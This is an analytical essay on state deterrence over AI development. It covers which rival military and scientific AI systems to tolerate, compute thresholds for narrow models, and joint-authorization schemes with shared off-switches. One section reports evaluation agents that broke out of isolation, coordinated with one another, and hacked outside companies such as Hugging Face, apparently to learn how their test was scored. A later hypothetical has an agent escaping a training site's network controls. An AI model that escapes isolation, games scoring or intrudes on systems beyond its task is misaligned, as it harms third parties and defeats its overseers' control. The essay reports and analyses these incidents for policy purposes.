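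A rival might worry most about who can use a defensive cyber model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain American organisations can use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released its predecessor, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Restricting access is a reasonable way to keep the model from criminals, but Beijing would see a powerful hacking tool available to American organisations but not to Chinese hospitals.

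American forces can also adopt commercial models quickly. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

Even purely defensive use of AI in cybersecurity could alarm a rival under MAIM, because covert cyberattacks depend on software flaws that the AI could help fix. But a ban on ordinary patching would leave data centres open to thieves and terrorists, so states that rely on sabotage would probably have to tolerate patching and accept that it will weaken their threats.

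### When test agents break into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the test, ExploitGym, agents must turn known flaws into working exploits and read a secret they are not authorized to reach. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the testing group METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored.

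OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). By then Hugging Face had disclosed that someone had attacked it.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI broke into other companies' systems during routine testing. Anthropic reported its fourth such incident in September, and OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal. Australia, as an American ally, could probably get a candid explanation from OpenAI, but China would have less reason to believe one.

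To the victim, an escaped test agent looks much like a foreign hacker. Both use real exploits, and a government hacker can rent the same cloud servers as an AI company. Investigators could check what the intruder looked for, since an agent that searched for test scores is easier to explain than one that copied chip designs or missile data. They could also ask the developer for its logs and compare them with their own. But an intelligence service could fake the logs or hide an operation inside a genuine test.

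How quickly the developer admits the break-in is useful evidence too. Suppose a government initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects developers to admit 60 per cent of accidents within a day, and expects an attacker to fake such an admission 10 per cent of the time. If a day passes in silence, the chance that it was an attack becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

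If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing might reasonably take the break-in for the first step of American sabotage. In an example with invented figures, a prompt admission would lower the estimated probability of sabotage to about 0.14. But a developer that takes a week to notice the break-in cannot reassure Beijing in time.

Better training may make such accidents rarer. OpenAI recreated the test conditions and gave its models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. However, a rival would have to trust OpenAI's account of these results. It would be easier to check compliance with a rule that cyber tests must run on machines with no outside connection, and Washington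 and Beijing could use the incident channel they have discussed to warn each other when isolation failed.

### Why a missile defence can look like a threat

Jervis pointed out that under nuclear deterrence, anything that protects one side's cities makes the other side less safe, because each side relies on its ability to retaliate.

Suppose a country has 400 nuclear warheads and its rival's missile defence can stop 90 per cent of incoming warheads. If the country fires them all, 40 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the arsenal, the country has only 20 left to fire back, and two get through. A missile defence that would be nearly useless against a full attack could therefore tempt its owner to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI-designed missile defence among their possible "superweapons" for this reason.

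The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide interceptors. American satellites spotted an inland Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

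Research caused a longer dispute. The treaty banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, but it did not ban research on them. American officials told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began once a prototype reached field testing, which the other side could observe. After Ronald Reagan launched a large missile-defence research programme in 1983, his administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test systems based on new technology, such as lasers, even in space. Moscow and many senators rejected this reading. The Reagan administration kept to the older reading in practice, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

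A limit that begins at field testing would be much less useful for AI than for interceptors. An interceptor has to fly before anyone can trust it, but engineers can test its guidance software on recorded radar data in an ordinary data centre. Rivals would do better to limit the interceptors and radars themselves, which they can still count from outside.

### Submarines, launchers and drones

Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive a first strike mainly because the enemy cannot find them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could make the ocean "transparent" by revealing submarines, and could also locate launchers on land. Tracking would have to be extremely good to disarm a rival. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is

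0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

At 99 per cent it would be about 0.90. The country might feel safe for years and then lose most of its protection after a fairly small improvement. The country also couldn't easily see this coming, since the improvement might be in software that sorts sounds or satellite pictures.

Commercial companies already do related work. MizarVision, a Chinese firm that uses AI to analyse satellite images and other open data, claims it can track moving American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The claim is the company's own advertising, and tracking missiles in transit is easier than finding hidden launchers. The OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026) describes unmanned ships, launched off San Diego, that use AI to process underwater sound. Their stated targets are ships, but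 the Chinese navy would want to know whether they could also detect submarines.

Drones are easier to classify because their range matters more than their software. A drone with a 50-kilometre range helps defend a coast but cannot reach missile launchers deep inland, while a long-range drone with the same AI could hunt them.

AI for logistics and translation poses little direct threat to a nuclear arsenal, though it would help an army attack as well as defend. European governments watched foreign railways near their borders in the late nineteenth century for a similar reason, but they did not treat every railway as an attack. If a rival threatened every army's supply software, there would be no military AI left for it to tolerate.

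### Human control and the false alarm of 2026

Early warning looks like the most defensive use of military AI, since a state that can see an attack coming has less need to strike first, but a false warning could start a war. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have rarely stated a shared limit on military AI. This one ruled out little that either was known to want, and neither can inspect the other's command system to verify it. It also covers only the final decision, so AI may still shape the information people use to make it.

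Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

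According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. CNN's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The chatbot had no control over any weapon, and humans made every decision. It may even have been a civilian product. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A government could not realistically ban such tools, but it could require analysts to mark any claim that came from AI and check it against the original intelligence before anyone acts. The same mistake could make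 a hospital's data centre look like a frontier project, so a state that threatens sabotage needs this rule as much as its rivals do.

### Three tests for toleration

A state deciding which of a rival's AI systems it can safely leave alone should ask whether a system could help disarm the state's retaliatory forces, how quickly and visibly the rival could turn the system to attack, and who has access to it. The word "defensive" is a poor guide to this decision.

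| System | Threat to retaliatory forces | How hard it is to turn to attack | Access that would reassure a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and translation | Small | Easy, but the effect is limited | Ordinary commercial use |
| Early warning | Small if it only detects launches | Hard if its sensors are fixed and face outward | Shared warnings of launches and false alarms |
| Short-range drones | Small | A longer range needs different aircraft | Visits to bases |
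| Models that find software flaws | Depends on the target | Very easy | Defenders in many countries |
| Nationwide missile defence | Large | Already useful after a first strike | Little would help without a limit on interceptors |
| Tracking submarines and mobile launchers | Large | Already useful for a first strike | Little would help |

The effect on retaliatory forces should count most, because a state that expects to lose those forces may attack even on weak evidence. Systems that track them would therefore be poor candidates for an exemption, even if their owner wanted them only for defence. The other two tests matter more for cyber models, which can switch from defence to attack almost immediately but can also protect people in both countries.

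OpenAI has said it is reporting the two flaws that Astra found in V8 to the software's maintainers. Once they fix the flaws, Chrome users in Beijing and Washington can install the same patch. An exemption for flaw-finding models could require that each flaw they find in widely used software be reported by a fixed deadline. Rivals could see the patches appear, but they could not count the flaws that a government had kept for itself.

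## Narrow scientific and domain-specific AI systems

"Narrow" is a more promising criterion than "defensive" for deciding which AI systems to tolerate, because it describes the system itself rather than its owner's intentions, which a rival cannot see. A model that can only forecast the weather cannot plan a cyberattack or design its successor, whatever its owner wants. But people use "narrow" in at least four ways, and many scientific systems are narrow in one sense and broad in another.

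### Four meanings of "narrow"

A system may be narrow because it was trained on one kind of data, can do only one kind of task, is used for one purpose, or cannot act without a person.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits most of these descriptions. It learned from protein data and outputs shapes, and scientists decide what to do with them. Its purpose is less narrow, since a protein's shape can help someone design a medicine or study a toxin. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast is similar, because its forecasts are useful to air forces as well as farmers.

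A driving system does one job, but it acts continuously without asking for human approval and may need broad knowledge. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, classes autonomous vehicles as narrow but notes that driving reliably enough for public roads takes extensive understanding of the world. A carmaker that added a general language model so that its cars could interpret handwritten road signs would still be selling a driving system.

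AlphaChip, which Google built to arrange the components on a computer chip, is narrow in all four senses. Google says it has used AlphaChip on several generations of its own AI chips, so even a system this limited can help a frontier project.

The chemistry model ether0 has a narrow purpose but is built on a general language model. FutureHouse, an American research non-profit, made it by further training a 24-billion-parameter model on chemistry problems.

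| System | One kind of data | One kind of task | One purpose | Needs a person to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GraphCast | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Driving system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaChip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ether0 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, unless someone connects it to laboratory equipment |

Inspectors could check the first two columns fairly well by reading the training data and examining what the model accepts and produces. The other two are much weaker grounds for an exemption, because an owner can change a system's purpose overnight and can replace the person between the model and a laboratory robot with a short program that passes the model's answers along.

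### Three proposals that rely on narrowness

The engineer Eric Drexler developed an early version of the idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers usually pictured superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. He instead expected "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for people. *Comprehensive AI Services*, an Effective Altruism Forum guide to his work, describes agency as optional in this scheme.

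His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, argue that research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating AI research would therefore lead to technology that improves itself recursively, and eventually to a service for every task. Together, these services would do what people expect of a general intelligence.

That is awkward for a deterrence regime, because the middle step closely resembles intelligence recursion. One service might propose training methods, another write the code and a third score the results. A rival that exempted each service as narrow would exempt automated AI research. Drexler was mostly describing where he thought AI was going, and he didn't offer narrowness as a rule for deciding what to attack. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his model still fitted reality quite well,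 though language models had diverged far from what he had anticipated.

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, does offer a rule. He thinks the worst dangers arise where three properties meet: autonomy (acting without much oversight), generality (a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones) and intelligence (expert performance). His regulations tighten as a system gains more of them:

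| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One, such as AlphaFold (intelligence) | Nothing | Possibly a safety case |
| Two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a permanent off-switch |

Above all of these, he would ban any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP a second, until governments agree internationally to lift the ban. His training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft agreement, so scientific models could use far more training compute.

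Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to separate, because pushing one very hard tends to raise the others. For example, it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He would therefore treat a system as passive only if it stayed passive after modest modification. A rival worried about breakout would want the same condition. But Aguirre is writing for regulators, who can settle a borderline case by asking for more evidence. A foreign government would have to decide from outside whether a system was "strong" in generality, and he gives no numerical threshold for it.

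MIRI's draft restricts AI development by size, with exceptions for some subjects. Scher and colleagues would permit and even encourage research on applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it did not advance general cognitive capabilities. The United States and China could each veto the draft's exceptions for uses such as medical technology, so a Chinese hospital's cancer model might depend on Washington's consent. The hospital would also have to show inspectors all its training data before a monitored run, though the inspectors could not remove any of it.

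### Which scientific models would pass on size

Many well-known scientific models take relatively little compute to train. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be 2 × 10^20 FLOP, but DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 2's training, on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, suggests something closer to 3 × 10^21. Both figures are below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval.

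GraphCast comes closer. DeepMind trained it for about four weeks (2.42 million seconds) on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each capable of 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak, that makes

32 × 0.4 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 2.42 × 10^6 ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP

so it would just escape. At 50 per cent it would need approval.

The largest biology models are much bigger, because they learn general patterns from enormous collections of sequences before anyone gives them a particular job. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reported just over 10^24 for the largest version of ESM3, which designs proteins. Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter for each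 letter, the total is

6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Training FLOP | Treatment in MIRI's draft, on size alone |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GraphCast | About 8.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed, by a small margin |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10^23 | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 (largest version) | Just over 10^24 | Ban |
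| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Ban |

Without exceptions, the draft would therefore prohibit new models similar to two of the best-known in biology, although neither can hold a conversation or write software. The problem was likely to grow, since the computation used to train biological sequence models had been increasing by a factor of 8 to 10 a year, according to Epoch AI. At the lower rate, training runs would grow from the size of xTrimoPGLM's to more than 10^24 in about three months.

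Proposals differ on how to count the compute used to train an adapted model. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP to teach chemistry to an existing general model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under MIRI's draft, only the new training counts if the original model is older than the agreement, so the chemistry training would need approval but fall under the 10^23 FLOP limit. Aguirre would add the original training, for a total of 2.005 × 10^25 FLOP, and would also count the training of any larger model the chemistry model learned from. His method is better for judging narrowness, because most of an adapted model's ability comes from the model it started with.

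Aguirre expects developers under a computation ceiling to spend perhaps half their allowance on a general model and the rest on making it superhuman at a few tasks. A rival might then find many systems sold as narrow tools that each contain a fairly capable general model.

### Narrow systems that are dangerous in themselves

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, showed that a narrow AI model can be dangerous. Its software normally proposed molecules likely to work as medicines and penalised those likely to be toxic. For a Swiss security conference, its researchers rewarded toxicity instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that the software proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, which was not in the training data. The company made none of the molecules, and making them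 is much harder than listing them, but the change to the software was trivial.

Biological design models present a similar problem. In 2025 researchers in California used versions of Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses may become treatments for infections. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but Evo 2 is free to download, so someone else could train it further on those viruses.

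Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found that fewer than 3 per cent of the models in its dataset had any safeguards against misuse, though the most capable models tended to have more. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* singles out a small group of models that predict a virus's traits, such as how easily it spreads or how well it resists drugs, from its sequence. Both a public-health agency responding to an epidemic and a weapons laboratory would want such a model.

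MIRI's draft would do little about narrow biology models if they were small, because its test is whether research brings superintelligence closer. Aguirre would move an expert virology system into a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, is a precedent for this stricter treatment. It required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower.

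The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids germ weapons, however someone designs them, and a model that predicts how a virus spreads would not give its owner the general technological dominance that MAIM's proponents fear. So a rival need not threaten to sabotage every virology laboratory. But a government that promised not to sabotage any narrow AI would have to spare that model, along with software for tracking submarines. It would do better to exclude such subjects from its promise by name.

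### What general models now contribute to science

In 2021, an exemption for narrow systems would have covered most of AI's best-known scientific successes, but that is no longer so clear. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of the difference.

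Research is harder to assess than test scores. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting, and outsiders cannot test how general the model is because it is unreleased.

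The evidence from biology is more disputed. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Claude, a general model, may have contributed something valuable, but Anthropic's claim doesn't show that it could have made the discovery without those scientists.

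Aguirre thinks science could manage without more powerful general systems. He argues that nuclear physics already has physicists, who need better tools. He accepts that cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". To illustrate the possible delay, suppose a hypothetical drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. A narrow model that makes design ten times faster saves 1.8 years. If general agents could also cut testing and approval time by a quarter, by planning trials and analysing their results, they would save another two years. Allowing only narrow models would then forgo slightly more than half of the possible time savings.

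Scientists could keep using the general models they already had if the agreement allowed it, as MIRI's draft does, but a freeze would deny them later improvements. If governments had frozen general models in the summer of 2025, when Scher and colleagues were setting their thresholds, mathematicians would presumably have been left with systems that solved one FrontierMath problem in twenty.

### A test for narrow systems

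A usable exemption would rely on features that inspectors can check and would leave out the developer's description of its purpose. It could cover a model that meets four conditions:

- The model accepts and produces only listed kinds of scientific data, such as protein structures or weather maps, and no general text or computer code.
- Its total training stays below a fixed ceiling, including the training of any model that it started from or learned from.
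- Its subject is not on a short list of exclusions, such as the traits of dangerous viruses, the design of AI chips, AI research and the tracking of nuclear forces.
- It would still meet the other conditions after modest further training or the addition of ordinary software.

AlphaFold and GraphCast would probably pass. AlphaChip would fail because of its subject, and ether0 because it works in general text.

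The test works poorly for DNA models. Yeast and smallpox DNA use the same four letters, so limiting the kind of data does not separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, and a little further training could extend Evo 2 to an excluded subject. The test could also exclude driving systems, which few rivals fear, because they may need language and broad knowledge to be safe. They would need their own exception, as they have in MIRI's draft.

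A determined cheat could also disguise text or code as protein data. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each of 20 common building blocks, and 20 letters are more than enough to encode any book or computer program. Inspectors would have to sample the training data and check that it described real proteins. The compute ceiling would also have to be high enough to allow models like Evo 2, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, and a disguised general model could be trained within that limit.

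### The Genesis Mission

The hardest case is a government science programme with as much computing power as a frontier developer. Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the US Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, and to use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that automate research. Its priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

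A month earlier, the department had announced Solstice, a planned supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each is roughly twice as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent of peak the machine would perform

100,000 × 0.4 × 2 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^19 operations a second

A computing cluster that could match the largest training run of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 72 days could also repeat GraphCast's training in less than two minutes and Evo 2's in under eight hours.

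The chemical weapons treaty requires quantities to fit the stated purpose, and Beijing could reasonably apply the same test to Solstice. There are innocent explanations for its size, since thousands of scientists may share the machine and will use it for simulations and for running finished models as well as for training. But the Department of Energy also maintains America's nuclear warheads, and in December 2025 it announced Genesis agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A rival would struggle to believe that general models and military work would stay out of the programme.

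The Genesis Mission as a whole fails the test because automating research with general agents is one of its stated aims. Some of its projects could still qualify if the laboratory kept them on separate equipment. A group of 1,000 Blackwell chips with no fast connection to the others could train a model the size of Evo 2 in about a month, but would need about 20 years to match the largest training run of 2025. Even with a ninefold improvement in training methods, it would need more than two years. The group would therefore be useful to biologists while leaving a rival plenty of warning. However, the rival would have to know that the fast connections were missing, and it could not check this by satellite because the network cables are inside an American government laboratory.

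## Authorization by several states

A developer whose frontier project is too large for any of these exemptions could ask rival governments to approve it before work begins. A rival that has approved the project and sees 400,000 chips start running already knows why. Approval can also let the approving states see inside the project and give them a claim on whatever it produces.

The claim on the result probably matters most. In the earlier calculation, a rival attacks when p × s × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the project is destabilizing, s is the chance that an attack succeeds, L is the rival's loss if the project succeeds, and C is its loss from attacking. Nobody would dispute the purpose of an open attempt at superintelligence, so p is 1. If s is 0.5 and C is 50, the rival holds back only if L is at most 100. The example set L at 1,000, so the terms of approval would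 have to reduce it by at least nine-tenths.

Sharing the result also gives the rival something to lose by attacking. If its share is worth 200, an attack pays only when

0.5 × L > 50 + 0.5 × 200

or when L is above 300. The terms would then have to remove 70 per cent of the loss. These numbers are illustrative, and no government is known to have offered a rival such terms for AI. The United States did once offer to share control of a technology that it alone possessed.

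### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a group of American officials and scientists proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that no single country should control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. An international authority would own the uranium and run the plants that could make material for bombs, while countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so a government that seized the ones on its soil would gain little advantage and would alert everyone else.

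Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher in June. He wanted punishment for violators to be guaranteed, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Controls would come later, and the veto would remain. Moscow understandably objected that the American order would open Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. It also expected countries friendly to the United States to hold most of the votes in the new authority.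 In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never put into effect.

Stalin might have refused any version of the plan. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later. But even a government with nothing to hide would have asked who had to take the first risk, and an AI plan would raise the same question. China would not want to open its data centres while American companies kept sole control of their best models, and the United States would not want to share those models before inspecting the data centres.

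### Plans for sharing control of AI

Hendrycks and colleagues end *Superintelligence Strategy* by imagining a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. States would then tolerate the kind of project that the proposed deterrence regime is mainly meant to prevent, but the paper includes no design for an institution to run it.

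Scher and colleagues do design one, though for much smaller projects. In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The parties could raise the ceiling on training runs after the agreement took effect, but they would have to raise it fourfold to permit another model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

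In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more ambitious arrangement, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The proposal sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to this.

Other writers want a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. That openness suits physics, but a laboratory that published a superintelligence would lose control of it. Politics has also affected CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

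MacAskill and Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, prefer the example of Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member began with about 61 per cent, and important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than its share:

61 + 12.5 = 73.5 per cent

The United States could therefore block any important Intelsat decision but could not take one alone. Later agreements capped each member's vote at 40 per cent. A leading AI power might accept similar terms because it would give up little at first, and its allies might accept them because they could not build the system themselves. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik. A similar AI project would probably leave out the state most likely to sabotage it.

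The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a recent extension of MAIM, is meant to include rival states. An international organization would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few secure facilities. At first, it would make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did, whose High Authority could bind member states. Each state would also keep its own means of monitoring and stopping dangerous work, so it would not have to trust the organization completely.

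| Plan | Who decides | Who holds the chips and weights | Who benefits | If a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised recursion | Several states, by rules still to be negotiated | Not settled | Participants, in negotiated shares | Rivals may threaten sabotage again |
| MIRI's council | The United States and China, each with a veto | Owners, with large clusters in monitored facilities | Users of existing AI | Others may still disable forbidden projects |
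| AGI consortium | Member states together | The consortium | Members, equitably | Not settled |
| CERN for AI | One vote per member | A joint laboratory | Everyone, if it publishes | The laboratory carries on |
| Intelsat model | Members, with votes weighted by investment | A jointly owned organization | Mostly investors | It loses its vote and its share |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | An international organization | The organization's own facilities | Members | The organization can cut off its chips, and states can intervene |

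China would have most reason to trust a plan that gave it both a veto and a share of the result. MIRI's draft gives China a veto but would produce no frontier model to share. The AGI consortium offers a share, but its value to China would depend on voting rules that nobody has written.

### Protective actions against unauthorized work

A state has reason to seek approval only if acting without it would leave the state worse off. Under Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, a member may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments should first try milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans. A state that acts has to explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may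 not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

This is much like MAIM's escalation ladder, except that states would agree in advance on what they may attack. It would make an authorized project safer, because anyone who attacked it would break the agreement and lose the protection from retaliation. Unauthorized work would become more dangerous. Suppose that 40 of the 50 units an attack costs come from retaliation. If the victim has promised not to retaliate, C falls to 10 and the attack pays when p is above

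10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02

instead of 0.1. A government that followed this calculation would attack a project it thought 98 per cent likely to be harmless. The requirement for credible evidence is meant to prevent that, but the attacker is the first to judge whether its evidence is good enough. A developer that forgot to apply, or whose authorization had just lapsed, would be in real danger.

States that never joined have made no promise about retaliation, so attacking them would remain as risky as before. It might also be illegal. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence, but the UN Charter recognises that right in response to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one.

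### An application from start to suspension

Suppose an American company asks a council of the United States, China and three other countries for permission to train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the largest run of 2025. The company would use 400,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Texas, and at 40 per cent utilization the run would take about 145 days.

The application has to describe the methods, the data, the intended limits on the model's abilities and the arrangements for the weights. Chinese reviewers cannot judge the danger without learning something about how the training works, and they cannot forget what they learn. If they learn a more efficient method, China's breakout time will shrink. Scher and colleagues accept that even their much more restrictive agreement would cede the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. The company could show reviewers only test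 results, but the reviewers would then be approving a project they did not understand.

The council then votes, which may end in deadlock. If China and the United States each have a veto, either can refuse a project because of a quarrel over chip exports or Taiwan. But removing the veto would repeat Baruch's mistake, since an outvoted China could still sabotage the project. A veto would give China a much safer way to stop it. The council also needs a rule for unanswered applications. They should count as refused, because if they counted as approved, a government that wanted more time might resort to sabotage. To prevent governments from blocking projects simply by ignoring them, the council could require written objections by a fixed date.

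If the council approves, it could divide the run into ten equal stages and review the model after each. Allowing five days for each of the nine reviews between stages would lengthen the run by 45 days, or nearly a third. During this time the host country has many ways to gain control without breaking any rule. American police guard the site, American officials issue the visas, and the foreign reviewers depend on company engineers to explain what they are seeing. After months of working on the project, the reviewers may also come to want it to succeed. Rotating them would help, though each replacement would need time to learn the system.

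The host could also seize the project openly. If Washington expelled the foreign reviewers and told the company to carry on, the partners would not have to spend time on detection or attribution, but they would still need 14 days to decide and 30 to respond, as in the earlier example. Their response would come too late if the seizure happened after day 101 of the training, when fewer than 44 days of work remain. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed guarding against seizure by spreading nuclear plants among countries. If half the chips were in Singapore, the Texas site would need twice as long to finish alone, and the partners could respond in time to a seizure as late as about day 123. But the two sites would have to exchange model updates constantly, and each would have a copy of the model that could be stolen.

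Splitting an encryption key among several states might protect those copies. For example, the key to the weights could be the height at zero of a straight line, with three states each holding a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two states could combine their points to find the line and recover the key, and no state could learn anything about the key from its own point. But the chips must decrypt the weights to use them, and a host with physical access to the chips might be able to copy the weights while they are decrypted.

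A joint off-switch would let the partners stop the run without attacking it. If the switch worked by sending a stop command, the host could defeat it by cutting the cable. A better design would have the chips stop unless each government renewed its permission, perhaps at the start of every stage. That would require chips that a determined government could not tamper with, which engineers have not yet developed.

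The more states hold a switch, the more often one of them will use it for a bad reason. If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any month, a five-month run with two holders escapes interruption with probability

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

With 30 holders, the probability is

0.99^150 ≈ 0.22

A reasonable compromise would be to let any holder stop the run for ten days but require a second holder's agreement to extend the stop. That might not satisfy a government that trusted none of the others, so the United States and China would probably each insist on the power to stop a run indefinitely.

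Finally, suppose that an AI agent gets past the site's network controls in the seventh stage. China stops the run, and the council investigates and withdraws its approval. The company still has a model that is more than half trained. Unless the authorization already specified whether to delete the model or lock it away, the governments would have to decide during a crisis, while an American company held it.

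### Whether a joint project is a monopoly

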